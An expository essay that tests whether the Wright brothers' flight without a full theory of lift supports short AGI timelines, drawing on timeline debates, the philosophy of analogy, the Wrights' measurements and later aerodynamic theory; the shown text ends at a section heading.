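# The comparison between aeroplanes and artificial general intelligence: what flight without a full theory shows about near-term AI

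## The argument from flight to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, including work that is new to it. People disagree about how soon anyone could build one, and some look to the history of aviation for guidance. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a powered aeroplane in North Carolina in December 1903, although nobody at the time could derive how a new wing would behave from the equations that govern the motion of air. Engineers might likewise be able to build a general intelligence without first working out what intelligence is, perhaps within years.

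Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People achieved powered flight without a fundamental theory of lift, the force that holds a wing up.
2. Building AGI resembles building an aeroplane in the relevant respects.
3. So AGI does not need a theory of intelligence.
4. So AGI may come soon.

Steps 1 and 2 support step 3 by analogy. Step 4 needs further support, because a machine could be possible to build without a theory and still be a century away.

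Some versions of the argument are milder. In *Principle Driven Engineering and Object Driven engineering*, Chaudhary responds to people on X who claim that AI developers must understand the human mind more deeply. Chaudhary points out that the Wright brothers had no doctorates in ornithology and looked for the principles of flight instead of studying birds for their own sake. But Chaudhary counts Bernoulli's law and the formula for lift among those principles. In this version, then, the engineer can skip most of neuroscience but still needs some kind of theory, so the argument does not reach step 3.

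### AGI, timelines and theories

Writers use "AGI" in looser and stricter senses. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the term for a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does, and just as well. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 between Tsvi and the researcher Abram Demski, Demski wanted to call the fairly general systems of that year "AGI" and keep "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for machines that do almost anything better than humans. Tsvi objected that half of their disagreement was about whether those systems were general at all. On Demski's usage, AGI has already arrived and step 4 of the argument from flight is true by definition.

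A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a short one puts it within about ten years. Forecasters usually give the probability that it will arrive by a certain year. Some forecast an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Demski gave this about a 50% chance of happening by around 2030 before the debate, and nearer 30% after it. Tsvi gave the AI companies' line of work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

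A fundamental theory is a set of principles from which someone could derive the behaviour of a new design without testing it. For flight, the usual candidate is the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of viscous fluids such as air. A fundamental theory of intelligence would let a researcher work out what a new program could do from a description of the program and its training. Engineering knowledge consists of measured coefficients, rules and test methods that predict whether a design will work, even if no one can derive them from principles. For example, a designer with a table of measured lift for a given wing shape can choose how large to make the wing without knowing why the shape produces that much lift.

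### Why the need for a theory bears on the date

If AGI requires a theory that nobody has yet, then forecasting AGI means forecasting a scientific discovery, which is notoriously hard. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* makes roughly this argument. It lists six problems in basic research (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability) and says AGI will take as long as solving them, which it considers hard to predict. If AGI requires no such discovery, then measurable trends that can be extrapolated, such as computing power or spending, may help predict when it will arrive.

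Tsvi argues more carefully that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them. Given that uncertainty, people should admit their ignorance and spread their probability for AGI's arrival over many years. Tsvi allows two grounds for more confidence, using bridges as the example. Engineers may be able to show by calculation that they have dealt with the central difficulty, which for a bridge is bearing loads. Or they may already have built the thing, or at least a proof of concept for its core elements. If the argument from flight works, it shows that AGI could arrive without the calculation, but a confident short timeline would still need the proof of concept.

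But Tsvi is asking for ideas, which need not amount to a theory. A researcher can stumble on an algorithm that works without knowing why it works, and the search may still take decades. So step 3 could be true and step 4 false, and much of the case against short timelines holds even if admirers of the Wright brothers' example are right about what it shows.

Another exchange in the debate addresses the need for theory more directly, without using the flight analogy. Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live discussion, compared AI research to whack-a-mole: researchers fix one shortcoming and another appears. He argued that anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs a systematic understanding of intelligence that deals with the shortcomings in advance. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, so they can take the obstacles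 one at a time. He thought AI safety was different, since there the first missed problem could be fatal. Mateusz answered that the shortcomings may share a common source, which piecemeal fixes are unlikely to remove in a reasonable time. He granted that such fixes might succeed with enough time and resources, but the claim under discussion was about 2030. Demski's reply defends step 3 well but gives less support to step 4, because unlimited retries take an unknown amount of time.

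### Where the objections fall

Some critics question the history in step 1. They can grant that the first flyers had no fundamental theory, but point out that these flyers had a good deal of engineering knowledge, so "without a theory" suggests more ignorance than there was. Step 1 then gives less support to step 3. If flight needed measured rules that predicted performance, AGI may need an equivalent, and somebody has to show that AI has one.

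One objection to step 2 is that an aeroplane is a narrow system, built for one kind of task. A general system has to cope with tasks its builders never had in mind, and success with a narrow machine may be a poor guide to whether that can be achieved.

Other critics grant the comparison but dispute the inference that general AI will arrive soon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likens present AI to the aeroplanes of 1910, which were dangerous, suited to daredevils and due for radical changes in technology. He adds that, in this analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon. Better aeroplanes cannot reach the Moon because the trip requires a different kind of vehicle, so one can agree with Brooks that AI has reached its equivalent of 1910 and still reject step 4.

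### The older use of flight in AI

AI researchers had already used flight to make a different argument, which is easily confused with this one. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1990s conference paper, Hayes and Ford argued that their field should stop treating the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, as its goal. They compared the disguises this requires to a beak and feathers glued onto an aeroplane. They thought that when nobody knew how birds flew, copying as much as possible was a sensible way to find out which parts mattered. But on their account, flight advanced quickly once workers gave up imitation and set themselves functional goals, as the Wright brothers did when they worked on power, lift and control separately. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where they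 write that aeronautical engineers do not define success as building a machine that pigeons would take for another pigeon.

The lesson is that an intelligent machine need not work like a brain, just as an aeroplane need not flap its wings. Whether its builders need a theory is a separate question, and most of the people who made the comparison thought they did, which is hard to reconcile with step 3. In Hayes and Ford's version, AI corresponds to aeronautical engineering and computer science to aerodynamic theory. Yazdani and Whitby (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier used flying objects to answer the philosopher John Searle's attack on the field. They proposed defining AI, on the model of aerodynamics, as a search for general laws of intelligence in people and machines. Ford (2019) was still making the comparison decades later, arguing that the laws of aerodynamics hold for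 any wing, natural or artificial, and the laws of thought hold for any reasoner.

One part of Hayes and Ford's history does support step 3. They write that aerodynamics progressed rapidly only once researchers could run controlled experiments on artificial flyers, and that the aerofoil came out of such experiments because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea. In this case, building artificial flyers helped to develop the theory. Their hopes for AI, however, were far from step 4. They doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch, and they advised AI researchers to stop trying to reproduce human intelligence and to enjoy making "useful idiot savants".

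Daniel Kokotajlo later applied the older point to AI timelines. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated things even where a simple design would work.

### What makes an analogy count

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "in the relevant respects" in step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature or one like it. As Norton notes in *The Material Theory of Induction*, bare analogy "authorizes too many inferences". The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent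 with" among line segments. Each swan has the same colour as itself, if one swan matches a second then the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third then the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logic has no bearing on flocking.

A similarity supports the conclusion when it is connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set three conditions: the source and target share observable features, those features are causally related in the source to the inferred one, and the target is not known to lack anything essential to the source. These conditions are somewhat too strict, because they would rule out Benjamin Franklin's reasoning in 1749. He predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning because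 lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity, but he knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points. Paul Bartha's later test is more flexible. It requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

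Most similarities between aeroplanes and AI fail this test. Birds and brains both evolved, and wing spars and computer chips are both non-living, but neither fact explains how anyone could fly without a fundamental theory. Repeated trial is a better candidate, because a designer who can build a model, measure its performance and alter it will learn which shapes work before knowing why. If this is how flight got ahead of theory, the argument applies to AI to the extent that AI developers can also test their designs without unacceptable losses and tell success from failure. Demski's point about retries is an argument of this kind.

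Differences between flight and intelligence, like similarities, matter to the comparison only if they bear on whether a builder needs a theory. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence has evolved once. That may hint that intelligence is harder to arrive at, which would count against step 4, but it has little to do with the need for a theory. A difference in the quality of feedback would weaken the argument more. Aeroplane builders could see whether a machine left the ground. Tsvi doubts that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, are good evidence of general intelligence, since they favour short tasks with clear marks of success. If Tsvi is right, trial and error gets poorer feedback in AI than it did in flight, and so is less able to make up for a missing theory, as step 3 requires.

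The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses of "plausible": worth taking seriously and investigating, and having some degree of probability. The case of flight can make step 3 plausible in the first, more modest sense, because a single example is enough to refute the claim that a new technology must always wait for its fundamental theory. It doesn't support a timeline for AI, which would attach probabilities to dates, because the Wright brothers' success without such a theory provides no dates for AI.

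## What the Wright brothers knew and measured

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began working on flight in 1899, experimenters had been measuring the forces on surfaces in moving air for more than 150 years. None of them could derive those forces from the equations of fluid motion, so step 1 of the argument from flight is right that the brothers had no fundamental theory. But the brothers inherited a formula for lift and several sets of measurements to use with it, and when those measurements proved unreliable, they made better ones.

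### From Cayley to Lilienthal

George Cayley, an English baronet, sketched the layout of a modern aeroplane in 1799, with a fixed, curved wing and a tail behind it. A bird's flapping wings both hold it up and drive it forward. Cayley separated the two functions, so that the wing supplied only lift and another device supplied thrust. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, calls this idea revolutionary for its time. It let experimenters study lift by itself, by moving a fixed surface through the air and measuring the upward force. Cayley chose his wing shape from such tests on a whirling arm, which Benjamin Robins had invented in 1742 to swing a surface in a circle. But Cayley wrote no equations for the motion of an aircraft and so, as Culick notes, had no quantitative basis for designing one.

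Otto Lilienthal, a German mechanical engineer, supplied many of the missing numbers. He measured the lift and drag (air resistance) of various wing shapes and published a book on the subject in 1889. He also built and flew gliders, swinging his body to keep his balance, until he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights estimate in *The Early History of the Airplane* that he spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and they thought lack of practice was the main reason nobody had solved the problem. In 1899 they wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for papers on aeronautics. They also studied a history of flying machines by Octave Chanute, an engineer who later visited their camps and exchanged long technical letters with Wilbur.

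### The lift equation

The papers gave the brothers a formula for the lift of a wing, which NASA sets out in the form they used:

L = k × S × V² × C

- L is the lift in pounds.
- k is Smeaton's coefficient, the force in pounds that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot facing it squarely.
- S is the area of the wing in square feet.
- V is the speed of the air past the wing in miles per hour.
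- C is the lift coefficient, which is the wing's lift divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. It depends on the shape of the wing and on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

Experiments had shown that lift grows in proportion to the area and to the square of the speed. Everything difficult about the flow of air goes into C, which NASA's *Modern Lift Equation Interactive* describes as "just a number" containing the complex effects of shape, angle, compressibility and viscosity. Once someone has measured C on a small model, the formula gives the area or speed that a full-sized wing needs to carry a given weight, but not the reason why one curve lifts more than another. (The circulation theory, which later helped to explain this, played no part in the Wrights' designs.)

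The standard value of k, 0.005, came from John Smeaton, an 18th-century English engineer who was designing windmills. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, people had accepted it for almost 150 years. Other experimenters had published figures as low as 0.0027, but the Wrights followed Lilienthal in using 0.005.

### The gliders of 1900 and 1901

The brothers planned to fly their first glider as a kite, with a man on board, so that they could practise for hours at a time in a steady wind. The 1900 machine had 165 square feet of wing. They calculated from Lilienthal's table that a wind of about 21 miles per hour would support it at an angle of three degrees, where his coefficient was 0.545. Their figures are easy to reproduce:

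0.005 × 165 × 21² × 0.545 ≈ 198 pounds

This roughly equals the weight of a light glider with a man on it. At Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, the glider needed a wind of 25 miles per hour and an angle nearer 20 degrees. Culick thinks it was then close to stalling, which happens when the air stops following the surface of the wing and lift drops.

For 1901 they gave the wing the deeper curve that Lilienthal had used, and they increased its area to 308 square feet, although nobody had thought so large a glider controllable. They expected it to fly at three degrees in a wind of 17 miles per hour:

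0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The glider weighed 240 pounds with its pilot and 100 without. A wind of 17 miles per hour would not hold up even the empty machine, and the brothers estimated that the actual lift was barely a third of the calculated amount. Chanute, who was watching, told them their workmanship was not at fault. They wondered whether air was leaking through the cloth, so they built two small test surfaces and air-proofed one, but found no difference in lift.

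On 18 September 1901 Wilbur gave a lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. The published text lists four likely reasons the brothers' gliders lifted less than they had calculated: their wind gauge had read nearly 15% too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20% too large, Lilienthal's figure of 0.545 was nearly 50% too large, and two stacked wings lifted somewhat less per square foot than a single wing.

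The formula squares the wind speed, which magnified the error in that measurement. A reading 15% too high raises the predicted lift by about 32%. Smeaton's coefficient was further out than Wilbur then thought. The brothers eventually settled on 0.0033, and the modern value is 0.00326. Correcting the coefficient lowers the predicted lift by only a third, but the glider had fallen short by two-thirds, so this correction alone would not have made the calculations match its performance.

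### The wind tunnel and the 1902 glider

The Wright brothers first tested Lilienthal's figures with a bicycle. According to NASA, they attached a small model wing and a flat plate to a wheel, fixed it to the handlebars and rode through the streets of Dayton, Ohio. If the figures were right, the lift of the wing would exactly balance the drag of the plate at a certain angle. The wing produced much less lift than the figures predicted, but conditions on the road were hard to control.

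That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end and a window in the top. Their lift balance compared the lift of a model wing with the force on a flat plate, and the ratio of the two is C. Because the wing and the plate were in the same wind, the brothers did not need to know its speed or Smeaton's coefficient. By NASA's count, they made between 100 and 200 models out of thin steel and tested them quickly, then chose about 30 for detailed study, changing only one feature from one model to the next. By their own account, the brothers measured nearly 50 surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees in steps of two and a half degrees, which would make about 900 readings.

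Once they had reliable values of C, k was the only unknown left in the formula. Wilbur calculated k from the records of the 1901 glider, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*.

According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, the brothers had found from their tests by mid-December that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. NASA adds that his numbers were right for his own wings, which were short with curved outlines, but did not apply to the long, narrow rectangles that the Wrights were building. Part of the mistake in 1900 and 1901 was therefore the Wrights' own, because they had applied a measured coefficient to a wing shape on which nobody had measured it. Without a theory connecting shape to lift, they could not tell in advance which other shapes Lilienthal's table would fit.

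Some results looked wrong. For example, the pressure on a square plate seemed to be higher at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to every earlier measurement. The brothers worked out how this would affect a weather vane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If the vane pointed straight into the wind, each plate would meet the air at 40 degrees. A slight turn would bring one plate to 39 degrees and the other to 41. The wind would push harder on the plate at the smaller angle, so the vane would keep turning until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees, whereas an ordinary vane would swing back. They built the vane, and it turned away from the wind as predicted.

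The Wright brothers designed their 1902 glider from the new tables and made nearly 1,000 glides with it that September and October, several of them longer than 600 feet. Wright and Wright say that these flights confirmed the laboratory work and let them calculate the performance of a new machine more accurately than anyone before them. This is their own assessment, but it is the best evidence that they could predict results, because they had the coefficients before they designed the glider. Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a website on the history of flight, says they were the first to check laboratory data of this kind against an aircraft in the air.

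### The 1903 Flyer

The powered machine of 1903, the Flyer, weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. Culick gives its wing loading, the weight carried by each square foot of wing, as 1.47 pounds, which implies an area of 510 square feet. With a round speed of 30 miles per hour and a round coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives:

0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds

Orville measured the airspeed of the first flight at slightly over 45 feet per second, or about 31 miles per hour. At that speed, a lift coefficient of 0.47 is just enough to carry 750 pounds. Modern engineers use half the density of the air in place of the constant k in the Wrights' lift formula, which changes the coefficient to about 0.6, the value Culick assumes for the Flyer. This calculation was made afterwards with round numbers, so it shows that the formula agrees with the flight but not that the Wrights predicted the result.

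With the older coefficient, the same wing at the same speed appears to lift far more:

0.005 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 1,148 pounds

This is about 50 percent higher than the true figure. A designer who relied on it would have expected 333 square feet of wing to lift a 750-pound machine at 30 miles per hour. The wing would actually lift about 495 pounds at that speed, and the machine would have to reach 37 miles per hour to leave the ground.

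The brothers needed an engine that would give at least eight horsepower and weigh no more than 200 pounds. When none of the manufacturers they wrote to offered one they trusted, they built their own with Charles Taylor, who worked in their shop. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 after a minute. They had planned for a total weight of 550 pounds but calculated that the extra power would allow 750 or 800, so they strengthened the wings and other parts.

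The Wright brothers had expected to take the theory of propellers from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers could not run a long series of trials, so they set out to design a propeller from calculation alone. They treated a propeller blade as a wing travelling in a spiral. Each part of the blade moves forward with the machine and sideways with the rotation, and these two motions determine its speed and its angle to the air. They could then look up the force on it, most of which points forward as thrust, in their wind tunnel tables. The problem is hard because the propeller also sets the air moving, which changes the speed and angle that the calculation started from. The brothers argued over this for months, and sometimes each persuaded the other, so that they still disagreed. By their account, the finished propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into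 useful work. They put this at about a third better than the propellers of Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley, who had both worked on large powered machines.

Chanute alarmed the Wrights that autumn by saying that machinery usually lost about 20% of its power in transmission. They had allowed 5% for the chains driving the propellers, and a 20% loss would have used up their whole margin. They hung bags of sand from a chain on either side of a sprocket, measured how much extra weight it took to move the chain, and got 5% again.

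On 17 December 1903, in a wind of more than 20 miles per hour, the Flyer made four flights from level ground. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground. The brothers had calculated that the machine would have more power than level flight required. In a letter of 8 January 1904, reproduced by Shapell, they wrote that its quick rise from the ground showed that it did.

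### Control in three axes

An aircraft can pitch (its nose goes up or down), roll (one wing drops) and yaw (its nose swings left or right). Most of the Wrights' predecessors wanted a machine that would stay level by itself. The Wrights wanted the pilot to balance it, and they thought Lilienthal's method of shifting his body would not work for larger machines. Gusts push harder on a bigger wing, but the pilot's weight stays the same. If the pilot could change the angle of the wings, the correcting force would also come from the air and would grow with the disturbance.

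The idea of controlling roll this way came from birds. Ornithologists disagreed about whether birds steered by shifting their weight or by moving their wings. *An Inkling of an Idea* describes Wilbur watching a pigeon make a series of manoeuvres that he thought were too quick to come from shifting its weight. He developed wing warping, which uses wires to twist a pair of wings so that one end meets the air at a greater angle than the other. In August 1899 he tested it on a five-foot kite, which also had a small movable surface to control pitch.

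Yaw control took the brothers longer to work out, and watching birds did not help. In August 1901 Wilbur noticed that the glider did not always turn towards its lower wing. Warping gives one wing more lift but also more drag, which holds that wing back and swings the nose the wrong way. The brothers put a fixed vertical tail on the 1902 glider to correct this. It helped in some turns, but in others the glider slid sideways until the low wing struck the sand. Orville suggested making the tail movable, and Wilbur proposed connecting it to the warping wires so that the pilot had less to do. These changes gave them control in all three axes. Culick reports that Air Force test pilots who later flew a simulation of the Flyer found it nearly unflyable with the tail fixed.

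The brothers had almost no theory for this part of the work. Culick points out that neither they nor any rival inventor wrote equations for the moments, or turning forces, on an aircraft. A steady glide has three unknowns: the speed, the slope of the path and the angle of attack. Balancing the forces gives two equations, and balancing the moments in pitch gives the third. The Wrights used only the first two, so they had to assume a value for one unknown, which Culick infers was the speed.

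The gap caused at least two stalls on 27 July 1901. On a curved wing at ordinary angles, the centre of pressure, the point where the total force of the air acts, moves forwards as the angle of attack increases. According to the books, it moves backwards, so when a gust raised the nose, Wilbur would have expected the wing to push it down again. In Culick's reconstruction, he corrected for this by raising the nose further. The brothers discovered the true movement within days and flattened the wing to reduce it. Their changes also left the rear edge curling slightly upwards, which made the glider almost stable in pitch. But they did not know why it flew better, and they gave the Flyer a strongly curved wing without the upward curl.

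The Flyer was badly unstable as a result. Culick calculates that if the pilot did nothing, a disturbance in pitch would double in about 0.6 seconds, slightly longer than an average person's reaction time. In 1904 the brothers tried to stop the rocking by moving weight towards the back, which was the wrong direction, and after two flights they moved it forward again. They solved the last of their trouble with turns at the end of September 1905, when they had only about 12 hours of flying experience between them.

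### Calculation or testing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, uses the Wrights as an example in an essay against reasoning by analogy. He says they calculated that their plane would fly before they flew it, and that its likeness to a bird played no part in the calculation. In a later forum discussion, one commenter objected that the Wrights copied wing warping, their central innovation, directly from birds and did almost no aerodynamic calculation for it. On this view, the Wrights relied heavily on experiment and little on formal theory. They collected existing designs from the Smithsonian, tested many of them in a wind tunnel and built a few at full size.

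Yudkowsky is right that the brothers calculated lift, thrust and power before December 1903, and the propeller design in particular came from calculation. But they had used the same formula, with sound arithmetic, when they wrongly predicted that the 1901 glider would fly as a kite with a man on board. The 1903 calculations succeeded because the brothers had since measured better coefficients, so the example does not show that anyone derived flight from principles.

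The forum reply is right about where wing warping came from, but "copied" is too strong. The pigeon gave the brothers the idea of controlling roll by moving the wings. They still had to work out how to twist a pair of rigid wings with wires, and that they would need a movable tail. The reply also misdescribes the wind tunnel. The brothers used it to measure wings separately from the rest of the aircraft, then designed a new glider from the measurements. This let them know what to expect from a design before they built it, which they could not have learned just by testing many designs and keeping the best ones.

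The Wright brothers were also willing to check their calculations against birds, even though they did not design by copying them. In a letter of January 1905, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur estimated that a flying machine could carry at most about 75 pounds per horsepower at 30 miles per hour. (The Flyer had carried about 62.) He added that the brothers would revise their views if someone proved that birds did much better.

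Another participant in the discussion cited the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, not heat, made it rise. They are a better example than the Wrights of invention without understanding. But aeroplanes leave less room for error, as Wilbur explained in his 1901 lecture. A steamboat with a tiny fraction of its normal power still moves, so its builders can start with a poor one and improve it, while an aeroplane with too little power cannot fly. The Wrights used gliders to practise without an engine, and used measured coefficients to work out how much engine power they would need.

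Step 1 is true, but it supports step 3 less than it seems to. The Wrights could do without a fundamental theory of lift because they had engineering knowledge that predicted lift. They had no such knowledge about stability and got by on trial and error, but their 1903 machine was barely controllable and they needed almost two more years to make it practical. In AI, the usual candidates for an equivalent of the Wrights' tables are scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power.

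## What the Navier-Stokes equations add

The Wrights' tables stood in for a calculation from first principles that nobody in 1903 could carry out. The principles themselves were already old. Claude-Louis Navier, a French engineer, arrived at the equations of motion for a viscous fluid in 1822, and the Irish physicist George Gabriel Stokes derived them in their modern form in 1845. For a fluid whose density does not change, they are:

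∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p/ρ + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is its pressure and ρ is its density. The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, applied to each small parcel of fluid and divided by the parcel's mass.

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the further change that a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. Water entering a narrow stretch of pipe speeds up in this way even when the flow is steady.
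- −∇p/ρ is the push from high pressure towards low.
- ν∇²u is the effect of viscosity, with ν measuring how viscous the fluid is. Fast fluid drags its slower neighbours along and they hold it back, which evens out differences in velocity.
- f is any outside force, such as gravity.

The second equation requires as much fluid to flow into any small region as flows out of it. Air can be compressed, but at the 1903 Flyer's speed of 31 miles per hour its density varies by only about a tenth of one percent, so the incompressible equations are accurate enough.

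Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own variation from place to place. Doubling the velocity everywhere quadruples this term, and adding two solutions does not generally produce another solution. Mathematicians therefore could not find the flow around a wing by adding simpler flows they had already solved.

The full equations were too hard to solve, and leaving out viscosity made the problem much easier but gave absurd answers. Jean le Rond d'Alembert had found by 1752 that a fluid without viscosity exerts no drag on a body moving steadily through it. If such a fluid starts from rest, it gives a wing no lift either. These results are surprising because leaving out viscosity looks safe for a wing. The Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by ν, is about two million for the Flyer's wing, which means that viscosity is very weak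 compared with the fluid's inertia.

An older rule, from Newton's mechanics, was no better. It treated air as separate particles striking the underside of a surface, which makes the force proportional to the square of the sine of the angle. For a flat surface as large as the Wrights' 1900 glider, at three degrees in a wind of 21 miles per hour, the rule gives:

0.005 × 165 × 21² × 0.0027 ≈ 1 pound

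Lilienthal's table had given 198 pounds. That was too high for the Wrights' wing, but Newton's rule predicted so little lift that a designer who trusted it would have given up on flying.

### Four meanings of "without the theory"

The statement that flight came without the theory could mean any of these:

1. **Nobody knew the equations.** This is false. Stokes published his derivation 58 years before the Flyer left the ground.
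2. **Nobody could solve the equations for a wing.** This is true, and it stayed true for decades afterwards.
3. **Nobody had proved that the equations always have smooth solutions.** This is also true, but it made no difference to design. A designer wants the approximate lift of one particular wing and can check it on a model. A proof about every possible flow does not supply that number.
4. **Nobody could predict whether a machine would fly.** This is false of the Wrights, who calculated the Flyer's lift and power from their wind tunnel measurements, although they could not predict how it would handle.

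Only the second meaning helps the argument from flight. It shows that engineers can build a machine whose behaviour they cannot calculate from first principles, and step 3 is the same claim about AGI. Similarly, a programmer can write down every arithmetic operation in a neural network and its training, but nobody can derive from them which problems the finished network will be able to solve.

The analogy is limited because lift has an exact definition in terms of the flow, while general intelligence has no agreed definition in terms of a network's arithmetic. Lift is the part of the total force from pressure and friction on the wing's surface that acts at right angles to the oncoming air. The Wrights' contemporaries therefore knew which quantity they could not calculate, and they could measure it with a balance instead. It is less clear what AI researchers would calculate, even if the mathematics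 were easy.

### Circulation

The first successful theory of lift is slightly older than powered flight. In 1902 the German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta published a calculation of the lift on a wing curved like Lilienthal's. Nikolai Joukowski, working in Moscow, published the general theorem in 1906, and engineers now name it after both men:

lift per foot of span = ρ × V × Γ

V is the speed of the wing through the air, and Γ is the circulation. The circulation is the air's speed along a closed loop around the wing's cross-section, multiplied by the distance covered and added up over the whole loop. If air moves faster over the top of the wing than underneath, the contributions from the top and bottom do not cancel, so Γ is not zero.

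For a thin wing, Γ is simply the average difference in speed between the upper and lower surfaces, multiplied by the chord (the distance from the front edge to the back). This makes it possible to work out what the air was doing around the Flyer. Each square foot of its wings carried 1.47 pounds at about 45.5 feet per second. The density of air is about 0.00238 in the matching units, so:

1.47 ≈ 0.00238 × 45.5 × 13.6

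The air above the wings was moving about 13.6 feet per second, or 9 miles per hour, faster than the air below them.

The theorem does not give the value of Γ. Kutta's and Joukowski's solution was to assume that air leaves the sharp rear edge of the wing smoothly instead of whipping around it, and only one value of Γ allows this. With that assumption, the equations without viscosity give a sensible answer. For a thin wing whose cross-section is an arc of a circle, the lift coefficient in its modern form is approximately:

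2π × (α + 2m)

Here α is the angle of attack in radians, and m is the height of the arc divided by the chord. The Wrights had to make and measure a new model for each curve, whereas this formula gives the effect of the curve directly. It also explains why a curved wing still produces lift when α is zero.

Later work on thin wings by Max Munk and Hermann Glauert in the 1920s made it just as easy to calculate the centre of pressure. For the same circular arc, its distance from the front edge, as a fraction of the chord, is:

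1/4 + m / (2 × (α + 2m))

If the height of the arc is one-twelfth of the chord, as on Lilienthal's wings, the centre of pressure is 44% of the way back from the leading edge at an angle of attack of three degrees and 37% at ten. The Wrights had to find out in the air that it moves forwards as the angle increases, but a designer with this theory could have known that before flying.

### Boundary layers, wingtips and computers

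The circulation theory predicts zero drag for a very long wing and cannot predict a stall. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, supplied the missing idea in 1904. Air touching a surface does not slide along it, so the air's speed must rise from zero at the surface to nearly full speed a short distance away. Prandtl argued that viscosity matters mainly within this thin boundary layer, and that the simpler equations work well outside it. On a flat surface with the Flyer's chord and speed, the layer would be about a quarter of an inch thick at the rear edge if the flow within it stayed smooth, and thicker if it became turbulent.

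Boundary layer theory allowed engineers to estimate the friction on a wing and to understand stalling. Over the rear part of the upper surface, the air moves towards higher pressure. The slow air in the boundary layer has little momentum, and when the wing is at a steep enough angle, this air stops, reverses and pushes the rest of the flow away from the wing. Engineers already knew from testing the angle at which a given wing stalled, but with the theory they could look for changes of shape that would delay the stall.

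The boundary layer also makes small models misleading. The Navier-Stokes equations imply that two incompressible flows past bodies of the same shape will have the same pattern if their Reynolds numbers match. A small model in an ordinary wind tunnel has a much lower Reynolds number than a full-sized wing, so early tunnels made thin wings look better than thick ones, although thick wings often did well at full size. In the early 1920s the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an American government agency, built a tunnel that Munk had proposed, which held air at up to 20 times normal pressure. Compressing the air lowers ν by the same factor, so a model one-twentieth of full size could have the Reynolds number of the real wing at the same speed. Engineers could therefore use the equations, without solving them, to work out when a test result would carry over to a real aircraft.

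Prandtl's other main contribution, the lifting-line theory of 1918, dealt with wings of limited length. Air escapes around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and leaves a trail of swirling air behind each tip. This pushes the air around the wing downwards, which reduces the lift and adds drag. For the best distribution of lift along the span, the added drag coefficient is:

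(lift coefficient)² / (π × A)

A is the aspect ratio, which is the span squared divided by the wing area. Changing A from 3 to 6 halves this drag at a given lift coefficient and increases the lift gained per degree of angle of attack by about 25%. Engineers could use lifting-line theory to correct measurements from one wing, such as Lilienthal's, for a wing with a different outline, so they no longer needed separate tests for each.

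From the 1960s, computers let engineers divide the surface of a whole aircraft into small panels and calculate the flow around it. Later programs solved versions of the Navier-Stokes equations. Designers could now compare many shapes before building any models, and could calculate the pressure in places without instruments. These programs usually do not calculate every swirl in a turbulent flow, because that would take too many points. By a common rule of thumb, the number of points needed grows as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4, and the Flyer's wing would need on the order of 100 trillion. Engineers instead represent the small swirls with approximate formulas adjusted to fit measurements. More than 120 years after the first flight, most aircraft design still relies on measurements as well as fundamental theory.

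### Who accepted circulation, and whether anyone can explain lift

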